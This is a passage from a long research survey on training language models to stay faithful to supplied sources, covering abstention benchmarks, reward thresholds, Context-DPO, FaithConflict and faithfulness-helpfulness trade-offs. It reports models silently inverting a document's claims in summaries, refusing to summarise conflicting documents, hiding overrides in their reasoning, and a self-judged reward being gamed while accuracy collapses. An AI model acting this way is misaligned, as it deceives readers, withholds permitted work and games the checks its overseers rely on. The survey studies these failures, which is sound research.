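| Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning on | 17.3 | 8.6 | 64.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning off | 32.1 | 5.6 | 52.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 23.0 | 7.5 | 57.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 32.6 | 7.7 | 49.5 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 12.2 | 48.4 | 32.4 |

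All but five of the 39 models over-answered more often than they over-abstained. (The count treats a model with reasoning on and the same model with reasoning off as two.)

The pairs matter because testing only answering or only abstaining can be very misleading. With reasoning on, Qwen3.6-27B correctly answered 81.4% of questions with a sufficient source, more than any other model. Olmo-3-7B-Instruct abstained on 87.8% of questions with an insufficient source, also more than any other model. Yet each model got both halves right for only about a third of the pairs.

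Every model showed some leakage, and in most families the larger models leaked more. The measure probably misses some cases. In one pair, the false source gives the singer Camila Cabello's native language as Catalan, and Llama-3.3-70B correctly followed it. When the researchers removed that sentence, the model answered "Spanish". This is over-answering, but the scoring rule counts it as an ordinary wrong answer instead of leakage because the reference answer is "Catalan".

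The example also shows that over-answering can be a matter of degree. The altered source still gives Havana as Cabello's birthplace, and the model inferred her language from that. Many readers would do the same, though the instructions required the model to rely strictly on the source.

Over-answering was often worst on questions that need several passages, where Qwen3.6-27B's rate reached 79.1% with reasoning on. Some of this may come from the test itself. The human check removed more than a fifth of the rewritten sources, but the researchers kept all 1,000 pairs made by replacing a passage, so a few of those sources may still contain the answer.

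### When does guessing pay?

Knowing which sources are sufficient, Zhang and colleagues could reward the right behaviour in each case:

| Source | Correct answer | Wrong answer | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Insufficient | −1 | −1 | +1 |

Suppose a model thinks there is a probability p that the source is sufficient, and a probability a that its answer would be right if so. The expected rewards are

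answering: p·a − (1 − p)

abstaining: (1 − p) − p

Answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when p > 2/(3 + a). This threshold is 50% for a model that would certainly be right if the source were sufficient, and 67% for one that would certainly be wrong. Even the second model should answer above its threshold, because a wrong answer to an answerable question earns more reward than abstaining. The reward therefore encourages a model to guess when the source contains the answer but the model can't work it out.

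The researchers also tried a symmetric version, which gives −1 to wrong answers even when the source is sufficient. The threshold is then 1/(1 + a). The table compares both versions with the reward from Gui and colleagues described earlier, using the values for Llama-3.1-8B. It shows how likely the source must be to contain the answer before answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining.

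| Reward | a = 100% | a = 80% | a = 50% | a = 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, main | 50% | 53% | 57% | 67% |
| Zhang, symmetric | 50% | 56% | 67% | never |
| Gui | 73% | 85% | never | never |

The right threshold depends on the use. Someone searching a company handbook may prefer a guess, while a nurse checking a dose would surely want the strictest of the three.

### What models learn from the mixture of examples

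A model that can't tell whether a particular source contains the answer can still learn how often sources do. If 75% of the training sources contain the answer, the model gets more reward by always answering than by always abstaining. If only 25% do, always abstaining gets more. Near 50%, neither habit gets much reward, so the model has more to gain from reading the source.

Zhang and colleagues varied this share while training three models with GRPO. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B with the main reward, averaged over the four sets of pairs:

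| Training sources with the answer (%) | Over-answering (%) | Over-abstention (%) | Leakage (%) | Both right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.1 | 74.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 25 | 16.3 | 15.7 | 3.1 | 52.8 |
| 50 | 13.1 | 14.5 | 3.4 | 62.2 |
| 75 | 37.4 | 5.8 | 7.9 | 48.8 |
| 100 | 99.6 | 0.0 | 24.3 | 0.3 |

Before training, the model over-answered 48.7% of the time, over-abstained 8.7% of the time and got both halves right in 33.4% of pairs. Training on the balanced mixture greatly reduced over-answering but raised over-abstention by almost six points. Training only on answerable questions, as developers often do when teaching models to use documents, taught the model to answer everything.

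The effect of the mixture seems less robust to the choice of reward than the researchers say, although they found the same general pattern with the symmetric reward. When only 25% of the training sources contained the answer, Llama-3.1-8B got both halves right for 67.0% of the pairs with true sources from ConFiQA under the main reward, but for only 1.4% under the symmetric one. Llama-3.2-3B fell from 65.1% to 2.3%, while Qwen3-4B fell only from 66.1% to 61.4%. With a balanced mixture, the choice of reward made little difference to Llama-3.1-8B on these pairs. The symmetric reward gives models less incentive to answer, so it probably requires a more carefully chosen mixture.

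The examples also have to come from the same place. In another experiment, the researchers took answerable questions from one dataset and unanswerable ones from another. The table shows what Llama-3.1-8B learned:

| Training data | Several passages: over-answering (%) | Several passages: over-abstention (%) | Single passage: over-answering (%) | Single passage: over-abstention (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
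| None | 56.6 | 6.5 | 45.4 | 6.0 |
| Answerable with several passages, unanswerable with one | 63.4 | 2.6 | 1.4 | 61.7 |
| Answerable with one passage, unanswerable with several | 3.3 | 95.6 | 83.2 | 1.1 |
| Both versions of each question | 18.1 | 10.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 |

With mismatched data, the model learned to recognise the dataset, perhaps by something as simple as the number of passages in the prompt. A developer who tested it on more data of the same kind would have seen excellent results, because the shortcut would have worked there too.

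Training on both versions of each question forced the model to look for the missing evidence. The model also improved on ConFiQA, which it wasn't trained on. The share of pairs where it got both halves right rose from 45.1% to 76.0% with true sources and from 19.1% to 42.4% with false ones.

### Learning to refuse without RL

Examples of justified refusals also matter when training uses fixed pairs of answers. Song, Sim and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG*, built a DPO dataset called Trust-Align from questions with retrieved documents. They counted a question as answerable if the documents supported at least one claim in its reference answer. If a question was answerable, the preferred response combined the supported claims with citations; otherwise, it was a refusal. To get the rejected responses, they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the same kinds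 of question, collected its mistakes and kept the worst half, which left about 19,000 pairs.

FRONT trains models to cite their sources but, unlike Trust-Align, has no special treatment of refusals. On ASQA, the documents were sufficient to answer 64% of the questions. Llama-3-8B answered 99% of all the questions after training with FRONT and 56% after training with Trust-Align.

The model often refused the wrong questions, even though the second figure looks close to ideal. Its published scores imply that it declined about 32% of the answerable questions and answered about 35% of the unanswerable ones. FRONT's model declined almost none of the answerable questions but answered about 98% of the unanswerable ones. Trust-Align therefore removed most of the over-answering but considerably increased refusals of answerable questions. Some of these refusals may be less harmful than they look, since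 a question counted as answerable even if the documents supported only a small part of the reference answer.

When Song and colleagues removed the unanswerable questions from the training data, the model answered every question on ASQA, as Zhang and colleagues' model did when it trained only on answerable ones. Its citation quality also fell, from 88.3 to 81.4. With the full data, the model's ability to decide when to refuse carried over to ExpertQA, which was not among the training sets. The model scored 67.1 on these decisions there, compared with 24.9 for FRONT.

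### Does training for reasoning weaken abstention?

Switching reasoning on made Qwen3.6-27B twice as likely to over-answer. Over-answering rose to varying degrees in 10 of the 12 Qwen models that Zhang and colleagues tested with and without reasoning. The clearest exception was Qwen3.5-9B, whose over-answering rate fell from 32.1% to 17.3% with reasoning on.

RL for reasoning may explain much of why models answer questions they should decline. It typically uses mathematics problems that all have answers and gives no reward for "I don't know". Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured the effect by training four models on competition problems. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of one set of unanswerable mathematics questions before training and 8% afterwards. Refusals fell for every model on all three sets tested.

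They then had o3-mini turn some of the training problems into unanswerable ones, for example by deleting a necessary number. The reward was 1 for a correct answer to an answerable problem or a refusal of an unanswerable one, and 0 otherwise. (This produces the same guessing threshold as Zhang and colleagues' symmetric reward.) Replacing 10% of the training problems had a dramatic effect on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

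| Test | Ordinary RL (%) | With 10% unanswerable problems (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable mathematics, refused | 8 | 85 |
| Unanswerable factual questions, refused | 9 | 99 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics), correct | 90 | 85 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics), correct | 72 | 72 |
| AMC 2023 (competition), correct | 57 | 50 |

Shi and colleagues tested accuracy only on mathematics, so despite the 99%, the model may also have started refusing factual questions that it could answer. Ten percent was also too small a share for the smallest model, which has 1.5 billion parameters. It still refused only 4% of the unanswerable mathematics questions, and it needed a share of 30% to learn to refuse reliably.

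*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 20 datasets of questions that are vague, rest on false premises, lack necessary information or have no known answer. Two models fine-tuned for reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built on. Both had learned by imitating written reasoning, so RL on the models themselves can't fully explain the drop.

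Kirichenko and colleagues also tested the copies of Tulu 3 that its developers released after each stage of training. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO generally improved abstention, and RL on problems with checkable answers then reduced it. But when a question lacked necessary context, the case most like a source that does not contain the answer, most of the drop in abstention came earlier, during supervised fine-tuning. The researchers suspect that the training data contained few such questions.

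Models often answer questions that they have recognized as unanswerable. In *AbstentionBench*, models expressed more uncertainty in their written reasoning than in their final answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models can detect that a question is unanswerable but fail to abstain. Letting a model reason at greater length therefore may not help. When Kirichenko and colleagues raised one model's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens, its accuracy rose, but its abstention stayed the same on one set of mathematics questions and got worse on another.

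Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, looked at where in the reasoning models notice that something is missing. They usually did so within the first quarter. The researchers then designed a reward for stopping soon afterwards:

reward = 0.5 + 0.5 · correct − 0.5 · (n − k)/n

Here, "correct" is 1 for a right answer or a justified abstention and 0 otherwise, n is the number of sentences in the reasoning, and k is the position of the first sentence that identifies missing information. If a model identifies the gap in sentence 10 and correctly abstains, its reward is 0.625 if it writes 40 sentences and 0.917 if it stops after 12. The model could also raise its reward by mentioning the gap later, but in practice its reasoning became shorter and it identified the gap at about the same point or earlier.

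Across four models, this reward raised the abstention rate on unanswerable questions by 17.5 points, lowered accuracy on answerable ones by 3 points, and shortened reasoning by 44%. But a plain reward for being correct also improved abstention, and it lowered accuracy by only 2 points. The plain reward gave full credit for abstaining on unanswerable questions, which made up about 60% of the training questions. RL can therefore improve or weaken abstention, depending on whether the training includes questions that the model should decline. Tsvilodub and colleagues used these rewards only on models with about 4 to 8 billion parameters. Their prompt also warned that information might be missing, so the models may abstain less when users give no such warning.

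## What happens when the source contradicts what the model believes?

A model may follow its stored knowledge even when a source plainly contradicts it. Researchers call this kind of contradiction a knowledge conflict. Suppose someone asks for a summary of a leaflet that says Hillary and Tenzing climbed Everest from the Tibetan side, but the model's training text contains many accounts of them climbing from Nepal. The model could report the leaflet's claim, replace it with the true one, or give both. In this section, a model "believes" a claim if it would state it with no source in the prompt.

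When the source and the model conflict, either can be right. If a company changed its chief executive after the model's training ended, a recent news article is right and the model is out of date. In the leaflet example, the model is right. Most research on these conflicts has tried to make models follow the source in both cases.

### Training a model to side with the source

*Context-DPO* (Bi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) introduced ConFiQA, a set of questions paired with false passages that several of the tests described earlier also used. Like CANOE's, these passages start from Wikidata facts, here about well-known subjects, and replace the key name with a wrong one of the same type. In one passage, the English footballer Bobby Moore is American and Željko Komšić is president of the United States. The question asks who is head of state of the country where Moore holds citizenship. A faithful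 response follows the passage and answers "Željko Komšić", while a "stubborn" one follows the facts and answers "Charles III".

Context-DPO trains on pairs of such responses, with the faithful one marked as better. If y⁺ is the faithful response, y⁻ the stubborn one and x the passage and question, DPO minimises

loss = −log σ( β · log[π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)] − β · log[π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x)] )

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss starts at ln 2, about 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1 and training makes "Komšić" ten times more probable and "Charles III" ten times less. The expression in the outer brackets becomes 0.1 × 2 × ln 10, or 0.46, and the loss falls to 0.49. The model therefore gains by promoting the passage's answer and also by suppressing the true one.

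The table shows how often models gave the passage's false answer to ConFiQA's simplest questions, which depend on one changed fact. The prompt in the third column told the model to rely on the passage. The last column shows how often models gave the true answer.

| Model | Before (%) | With a prompt (%) | Imitating faithful responses (%) | Context-DPO (%) | True answer, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
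| Llama-2-7B | 61.5 | 77.3 | 63.2 | 92.3 | 25.6 → 3.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 35.8 | 32.7 | 36.9 | 69.7 | 44.3 → 12.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 39.3 | 60.3 | 39.4 | 78.6 | 40.5 → 11.0 |
| Qwen2-7B | 24.0 | 58.0 | 24.8 | 74.3 | 43.3 → 11.6 |

Fine-tuning on the faithful responses alone had almost no effect, so comparing them with the stubborn responses seems to have been essential. The method also worked on harder questions, raising Llama-3-8B's rate from 21.7% to 48.9% when every fact in a chain of two to four was false.

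Before training, the newer and stronger models followed the passage least. GPT-4o gave the passage's answer to only 12.1% of the simplest questions. This may be because stronger models know more and are better at recognising an absurd passage.

In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) train Qwen3-4B-Base with RL, using the model's own judgments as a reward. After the model answers a question about a passage, the same model is asked whether the context supports the answer, "regardless of whether it seems factually correct". The reward is the logarithm of the probability it assigns to "yes", so a probability of 0.9 gives a reward of −0.11 and a probability of 0.2 gives −1.61. The researchers rescale this reward and an ordinary reward for matching the reference answer so that neither dominates, then add the two.

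Training used 1,600 examples from eight reading-comprehension datasets, and testing used 300 false passages from FaithEval. The untrained model chose the passage's answer 28.2% of the time. This rose to 61.8% after training with the ordinary reward alone and to 70.4% when the self-judged reward was added. Most of the gain therefore came from ordinary training on questions about passages, a task for which this base model had not been fine-tuned. The self-judged reward added 8.6 points, not far beyond what chance could produce with 300 questions.

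Training with both rewards also lowered average accuracy on the eight ordinary datasets, from 62.1% with the ordinary reward alone to 57.0%. Nearly two thirds of the decline came from DROP, whose questions require arithmetic or counting over a passage. Accuracy there fell from 50.7% to 24.2%.

A model that is rewarded according to its own judgments can also learn to write wrong answers that it will judge correct. In long training runs on school mathematics, where the model judged only whether its answer was correct, the reward kept rising while accuracy collapsed. The solutions filled up with phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Showing the judge the true answer for just 1% of the problems largely prevented this, but averaging the verdicts of four models did not.

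### One document, two claims

A low score on ConFiQA could mean that the model favored its own belief over the source, but it could also mean that the model misread the source. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei and colleagues separated these two explanations using FaithConflict, a dataset of 940 pairs of documents that are identical except for their main claim. Each document is about 264 words long and presents the claim as the conclusion of a large multi-institution study. In one pair, one document concludes that babies should sleep on their backs, which models believe, and the other concludes that they should sleep on their stomachs, which is dangerous.

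The model has to summarise each document in one sentence. The main measure is

FaithGap = share of agreeing documents summarised faithfully − share of conflicting documents summarised faithfully

A model that is careless with all documents would do badly on both versions and have a gap near zero. A positive gap means a model changes documents because of what they claim.

A language model sorted the summaries into eight kinds. It agreed with the majority of five human annotators about which summaries were faithful on all 100 examples checked. For each kind, the table gives an invented summary of the Everest leaflet as an example and the share of summaries of the conflicting documents that were of that kind. It includes results for Tulu-3 70B before and after DPO.

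| Kind | Illustration | Tulu-3 before DPO (%) | Tulu-3 after DPO (%) | GPT-4o (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | They climbed from the Tibetan side. | 92.9 | 65.5 | 78.4 |
| Faithful, with a separate disclaimer | They climbed from the Tibetan side. [Note: other sources say Nepal.] | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Hedging | They supposedly climbed from the Tibetan side. | 3.5 | 3.6 | 6.0 |
| Editorial label | The leaflet falsely states that they climbed from the Tibetan side. | 0.6 | 5.0 | 5.2 |
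| Appended correction | They climbed from the Tibetan side. However, the real route was through Nepal. | 0.2 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Reframing | This is a fictional account of the climb. | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Refusal | I can't summarise this leaflet. | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Silent inversion | They climbed from Nepal. | 2.8 | 23.9 | 8.2 |

Silent inversion is the worst of these for readers, who come away believing that the document makes the opposite of its actual claim. A moderator using such summaries to find dangerous advice would read that the document recommends putting babies on their backs, and would leave it up.

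The boundary between faithful and unfaithful is debatable in places. The phrase "according to the document" counts as hedging, and so as unfaithful, when the document presents its claim as confirmed. An appended correction also counts as unfaithful, while a separate disclaimer is allowed, though the two differ mainly in layout. The measure therefore overstates how often a reader would be misled.

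### How large the gap is

Across the 22 models and training checkpoints, the gap ranged from 3.8 points for a Tulu-3 8B checkpoint with no safety training to 32.3 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The table shows the gap for seven models, with and without a request to reason first. The last two columns give the share of conflicting documents summarised faithfully, first with the plain request, then with an explicit instruction to be faithful.

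| Model | Gap | Gap with reasoning | Faithful, plain request (%) | Faithful, with instruction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.2 | 12.4 | 89.9 | 87.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 26.1 | 40.7 | 69.6 | 86.8 |
| Tulu-3 70B, after DPO | 31.2 | 26.1 | 65.5 | 77.2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 10.7 | 11.2 | 86.7 | 80.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.8 | 24.7 | 83.2 | 97.0 |
| GPT-4o | 20.5 | 21.1 | 78.6 | 96.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.3 | 32.1 | 66.7 | 75.5 |

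Within each of the five open families, the larger finished model had the wider gap. The difference was large for Llama-3.1 but small for Gemma-3, where the gap was 10.7 points at 12 billion parameters and 13.5 at 27 billion. Size can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek-V3 is far larger than Llama-3.1-70B but had a smaller gap, and before DPO the 70-billion-parameter Tulu-3 had a smaller gap than the 8-billion one.

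Models with similar gaps can also behave very differently. After DPO, silent inversions made up about 70% of Tulu-3 70B's unfaithful summaries. Claude Sonnet 4.6, by contrast, declined to summarise 46.6% of the conflicting documents on health, science and social groups, and silently inverted 1.3% of them. On facts and mathematics, it appended a correction 23.4% of the time. These refusals and corrections account for at least three quarters of its unfaithful summaries. They are irritating to someone who wanted a summary, but they don't deceive anyone. The phrase "silently override" in the paper's title therefore fits Tulu-3 much better than Claude.

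The documents are artificial and more forceful than most real ones, so Zahraei and colleagues also tested seven models on 328 real posts containing health misinformation. Between 37% and 46% of the summaries counted as unfaithful, but silent inversion almost disappeared, with 2 cases in 4,592 responses. The most common failure was hedging, such as writing that a Reddit user "claims" something. That seems a fair way to describe a Reddit post, so these percentages are probably a poor measure of how often models distort what real people write.

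None of the models in the table is its developer's latest. Zahraei and colleagues queried the commercial ones in May 2026, and Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek have all released newer models. They tried Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in a further test that replaced the summary with other tasks, such as answering a question about the document, but got no usable output. It is unknown whether the gap kept widening in the strongest models of late 2026.

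### Is safety training to blame?

Zahraei and colleagues call the effect "alignment-induced unfaithfulness". They suggest that preference training penalises a model heavily for repeating a harmful claim and only lightly for misreporting a source, so the model learns to change the claim. Some of the evidence fits this explanation. In Tulu-3 70B, the gap was 4.2 points after supervised fine-tuning and 31.2 after DPO, and silent inversions on the documents about health, science and social groups rose from 6.2% to 46.9%. Averaged over all 22 models, the gap was 30.7 points for these sensitive documents and about zero for contested questions, such as whether neuroscience can fully explain consciousness.

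But it was also 16.8 points for plain facts and mathematics, where no safety rule requires a model to change a statement such as "the integral of x³ is x⁴ + C".

The best test of the explanation is a training run that Zahraei and colleagues carried out themselves. They took the pre-trained Llama-3.1-8B through Tulu-3's supervised fine-tuning and DPO twice, once with all the data and once after removing the examples that a language model had classified as safety-related. The removal clearly took effect, since the final model's score on safety tests fell from 80.1 to 48.4. The table shows the gaps:

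| Training | All documents | Sensitive claims | Facts and mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, all data | 9.7 | 17.1 | 10.0 |
| Supervised, no safety data | 8.7 | 14.9 | 10.3 |
| Then DPO, all data | 21.8 | 40.4 | 20.8 |
| Then DPO, no safety data | 20.2 | 32.9 | 25.0 |

Removing safety training reduced the overall gap by 1.6 points, which is within the sampling error for 940 documents. For sensitive claims, about four fifths of the gap remained. DPO widened the overall gap by 12.1 points with the safety data and by 11.5 without it. Zahraei and colleagues conclude that safety training is a primary driver for sensitive claims, but it seems from their figures to be a contributing cause, since removing the main cause should have closed most of the gap.

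(The filter may have missed some examples, and a safety score of 48.4 shows that the model still avoided some harmful requests. A stricter filter might have had a larger effect.)

A more ordinary explanation is that preference data rewards correct answers. Most prompts in such data are questions, where correcting a falsehood is good, and the model may carry this habit over to summaries. Zahraei and colleagues' test of the reward model released with Tulu-3 offers some support. They gave it pairs of templated responses, one faithful to the document and one not. For claims like "the Sun orbits the Earth", it scored the faithful response higher in only 23.1% of pairs. For false claims in hard mathematics, it did so in 95.7%, perhaps because it didn't detect the errors. It also usually preferred the faithful response on contested claims and, less consistently, on sensitive ones, so it doesn't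 always favor overriding the source.

Changing the preference pairs changes the result. Zahraei and colleagues reran the DPO stage of Tulu-3 8B on 1,119 pairs in which the better response was a faithful summary of a conflicting source. The retrained model had a gap of 10.7 points, compared with 21.6 for the released DPO version, a reduction they describe as halving the gap. However, the supervised model from which both versions started had a gap of 6.3 points and summarised 88.4% of conflicting documents faithfully, compared with 86.7% for the retrained model, so on this measure the new pairs did no better than skipping DPO. The researchers didn't test whether the retrained model had kept its safety training or general abilities.

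### Reasoning, instructions and steering

Asking a model to think about what the document claims before summarising it widened the gap for 17 of the 22 models and narrowed it for 5. Zahraei and colleagues attribute the widening to larger, more aligned models reasoning their way into overriding the source, and Llama-3.1-70B fits that explanation. But four of the five models whose gap narrowed were the Tulu-3 models trained with DPO, while the supervised Tulu-3 70B went from a small gap of 4.2 points to 15.3. Smaller models often hedged more when they reasoned. But on the real health posts, reasoning made all seven models more faithful.

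Claude Sonnet 4.6's gap hardly changed, but only because reasoning made it less faithful to both versions. It summarised 42.4% of the agreeing documents faithfully, down from 99.0%, and 10.3% of the conflicting ones. Although it had only been asked to summarise the text, it often described the document as fabricated or a parody. In a sense it was right, since the researchers had filled in templates that describe an impressive study without giving any data.

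A model's written reasoning doesn't always show that it has overridden the source. Claude usually argued openly that the source was misinformation, but for 13.4% of the conflicting documents, GPT-4o's reasoning covered things like the study's methods and never mentioned changing the claim.

Telling models to report only what the document states, without adding knowledge, opinion or judgment, helped most of those with large gaps in faithfulness between agreeing and conflicting documents. Of the 15 models tested, ten improved, one stayed the same and four got worse. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o became almost as faithful to conflicting documents as to agreeing ones. Even so, when a document stated that nuclear radiation always kills immediately at any dose, GPT-4o summarised it as a study "refuting" that claim.

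Telling Gemma-3-12B to add no judgment lowered its faithfulness on documents with claims about social groups from 86.9% to 60.6%. Without this instruction, the model had often reported the claim and added a separate note disagreeing with it, which counts as faithful. The instruction ruled out these useful notes, and the model dropped them, but it didn't simply report the claims.

Zahraei and colleagues also looked for the override inside Gemma-3-27B. For 82 pairs of documents, they subtracted the model's activations on the agreeing version from those on the conflicting version. A single direction accounted for 75.6% of the variation in these differences. They removed that direction from the activations on 30 documents, 12 of which the model had summarised unfaithfully. The summaries of 11 of those 12 became faithful, and one of the other 18 became unfaithful. However, the researchers had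 picked these documents by hand, and when they scored a different subset with a second method, only 4 of 6 summaries became faithful.

Pushing the activations along a similar direction in an earlier layer raised faithfulness from 76% to 93% on 100 documents, but the benefit collapsed at about twice the best strength. One end of the direction corresponds to "according to" in more than ten languages, and the other to words such as "despite" and "unfortunately". The direction therefore seems to control whether the model attributes a claim or disputes it. Nobody has shown that it would stop a model from inventing details, which is a different kind of unfaithfulness.

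### When following the source is the mistake

A summary should tell the reader what the document contains. If a model corrects the document's claims in the summary, the reader can't judge the document, and the correction may be wrong. Zahraei and colleagues argue for faithfulness only in requests like this. Someone who asks whether to drink bleach wants the truth, even if a document in the prompt recommends drinking it.

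Many people who ask a question with retrieved documents also want a true answer, but most training methods treat their requests like requests for a summary. The passages in ConFiQA are false, so Context-DPO succeeds on it when the model repeats a planted falsehood. Llama-3-8B repeated 35.8% of these falsehoods before training and 69.7% afterwards. This change would benefit anyone who can get a false page into the search results.

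On a second set of questions, from Natural Questions with altered passages, training raised the share of Llama-3-8B's responses containing the false answer from 60.7% to 98.4% and cut the share containing the true answer from 69.5% to 8.5%. The two starting figures add up to 130%, so at least 30% of the original responses contained both answers, compared with at most 8.5% after training. Some of the responses lost in training probably pointed out that the passage disagreed with the known facts, as a careful reader would want.

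Bi and colleagues checked whether the training had made the models less truthful. Scores on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, changed by no more than about two points. But the prompts contained no documents, so the test shows that the models kept their stored knowledge but not whether they still use it when a document is wrong.

Rentschler and Roberts came closer to measuring this risk in an experiment on school mathematics. During training, each prompt contained a problem and its correct answer. At test time, they replaced that answer with a random one from another problem. The models rewarded for correct answers had learned to rely on the supplied answer, and tended to invent reasoning that led to the wrong number. A model rewarded for solutions that followed logically from the question mostly ignored the wrong answer and got over 80% of the problems right. A model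 can evidently learn not to check a supplied text if that text is always reliable in training, although arithmetic is much easier to check than a date or a name.

To be right as often as possible, a model should side with whichever is less likely to be wrong, the document or its own answer. Suppose 5% of retrieved documents are wrong on the point in question, and the model's errors are independent of theirs. On an obscure subject, where the model is wrong 20% of the time, the document is right and the model wrong in 0.95 × 0.20 = 19% of cases, and the reverse happens in 0.05 × 0.80 = 4%. Siding with the document is then the better choice by almost five to one. For a famous fact that the model gets wrong only 1% of the time, the figures are about 1% and 5%, so the model should keep its own answer.

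Context-DPO trains on the second kind of fact. Bi and colleagues chose popular subjects so that models would recall the facts well, which helps when testing whether a model follows its source. But training on them teaches the model to follow the source even where its own knowledge is most reliable. The training passages are also always false, so the model never has to learn when to rely on one.

### Reporting the source and disagreeing with it

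A model can avoid choosing between repeating the source and correcting it by putting its disagreement in a separate note. For example, it could write, "According to the leaflet, they climbed from the Tibetan side. [Note: other sources say Nepal.]" The reader then learns what the leaflet contains and that it may be wrong, and can ignore the note if they distrust the model.

Models rarely add a separate disclaimer unprompted. Gemma-3-27B added one to 24.4% of its summaries of the sensitive documents, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so for only 2.1% of all the conflicting documents, and Tulu-3 70B never did. A disclaimer can also be wrong, for instance when the source is newer than the model's training data, and a program that extracts data for a spreadsheet may have nowhere to put one.

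A basic faithfulness reward would discourage the disclaimer. Nothing in the leaflet supports the sentence about Nepal, so the two-sentence answer earns 0.5, while the first sentence alone earns 1.0. A reward for truth, like the probes described earlier, could penalise a faithful report of the leaflet's mistake unless the answer attributed the claim to the leaflet. To encourage both sentences, a reward would have to score the report of the leaflet for faithfulness and the disclaimer for truth.

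Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *From Faithfulness to Correctness*, built a reward model that makes both judgments, though not for this purpose. Their example is the question of when George Orwell wrote *1984*. The supporting document says the novel was published in 1949, and the answer says that Orwell wrote it that year, when by their account he had written it in 1948. They worry that a model penalised for this answer might learn to distrust the document, which was accurate. (A strict checker would reject the answer too, since being published in 1949 isn't the same as being written then. It's a misreading more than a case of a bad source.)

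For each sentence of an answer, the reward model first decides whether the documents support it, then writes out some reasoning, and finally decides whether it is correct. To train it, people labelled 93,322 sentences answering queries from a Tencent search engine. One annotator marked whether the documents supported a sentence. Another, who was free to search the web, marked whether it was correct and explained why. After supervised training, RL rewarded the model for matching both labels:

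reward = c + 0.5 · f

where c is the score for judging correctness and f the score for judging faithfulness. About 87% of the sentences were correct, so the model could do well by approving everything. Ma and colleagues therefore added a bonus for catching an incorrect sentence and a penalty for missing one.

The table compares it with simpler reward models, first by F1 score for finding incorrect sentences and then by how often each model picked out the worst of several answers to a query.

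| Reward model | Incorrect sentences (F1) | Worst answer found (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Judges the whole answer | 25.6 | 32.2 |
| Judges each sentence's correctness | 31.9 | 34.8 |
| Faithfulness, then correctness | 32.4 | 34.8 |
| Faithfulness, reasoning, then correctness | 33.8 | 36.4 |
| The same, after RL | 34.5 | 36.9 |

Judging faithfulness first made almost no difference without the reasoning step. The full method improved on the sentence-by-sentence judge by less than three points and still did poorly, which illustrates how much harder it is to check whether a claim is true than whether the source supports it.

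Ma and colleagues then used it to train Qwen2.5-32B, together with a second reward for useful answers. As judged by GPT-4.1, the number of fully correct answers rose from 48 to 59 on 94 difficult queries and from 66 to 86 on 100 easier ones. Training with the usefulness reward alone raised these numbers to 53 and 76, so part of the gain came from that reward. They did not train a model with the simpler sentence-by-sentence judge, so it is unclear whether considering faithfulness first improved the final answers.

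The reward for the trained model also uses only the final verdict on correctness. A model would lose reward for writing "They climbed from the Tibetan side" in a summary of the leaflet, and would gain reward for changing the route to Nepal without saying so. The method therefore suits a search engine, whose users want the right answer, but would be a poor way to train a summariser. Ma and colleagues already had the two labels that a reward for disclaimers needs, but did not use them to score different parts of an answer by different standards.

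## Does training for faithfulness make a model less helpful?

Training a model to stay close to its source could make it less helpful in several ways, any of which can occur without the others. Suppose a developer trains a model on thousands of questions about documents like the Everest leaflet. The model might become worse at following instructions and answer a request for a birthday poem with a five-word phrase. It might answer questions about the climb with accurate extracts that readers find less useful than an explanation. It might also lose general ability, for example in mathematics.

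### Training on documents and on instructions

*Dancing in Chains* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provides early evidence of a conflict between faithfulness and following instructions. The researchers trained small models on two kinds of data, one after the other. The grounded data consisted of news articles to summarise and questions paired with retrieved passages. The instruction data consisted of open-ended requests, excluding any that came with a document. The models learned by imitating example answers, without a faithfulness reward.

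LLaMA-7B was trained first on grounded tasks and then on instructions. The instruction training raised GPT-4's rating of how well it followed instructions from 0.30 to 0.74, but its faithfulness on summaries and full-sentence answers, as scored by an entailment classifier, fell from 0.82 to 0.55. The overlap between its answers and the reference answers barely changed, so a developer who checked only overlap would have missed the drop in faithfulness.

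Training in the opposite order made the model more faithful but worse at following instructions. Vicuna-7B is a version of LLaMA-7B that had already been trained on chatbot conversations. After training on the grounded tasks, its instruction-following score fell from 0.79 to 0.49, a drop of 37.9%.

Answer length could explain some of this. The example answers averaged 305 tokens in the instruction data, 76 for the news summaries and 6 for one set of questions. A model that learns to write longer answers has more chances to add something unsupported, and GPT-4 may give a very short answer a low rating. Wu and colleagues therefore scored LLaMA's short and long answers separately. Faithfulness fell substantially in both groups, but more in the long one. Vicuna's instruction-following score fell by 36.8% on a random sample of requests and by 22.0% on requests where its answers had stayed about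 the same length, so length seems to account for some but not most of the loss.

### RESET

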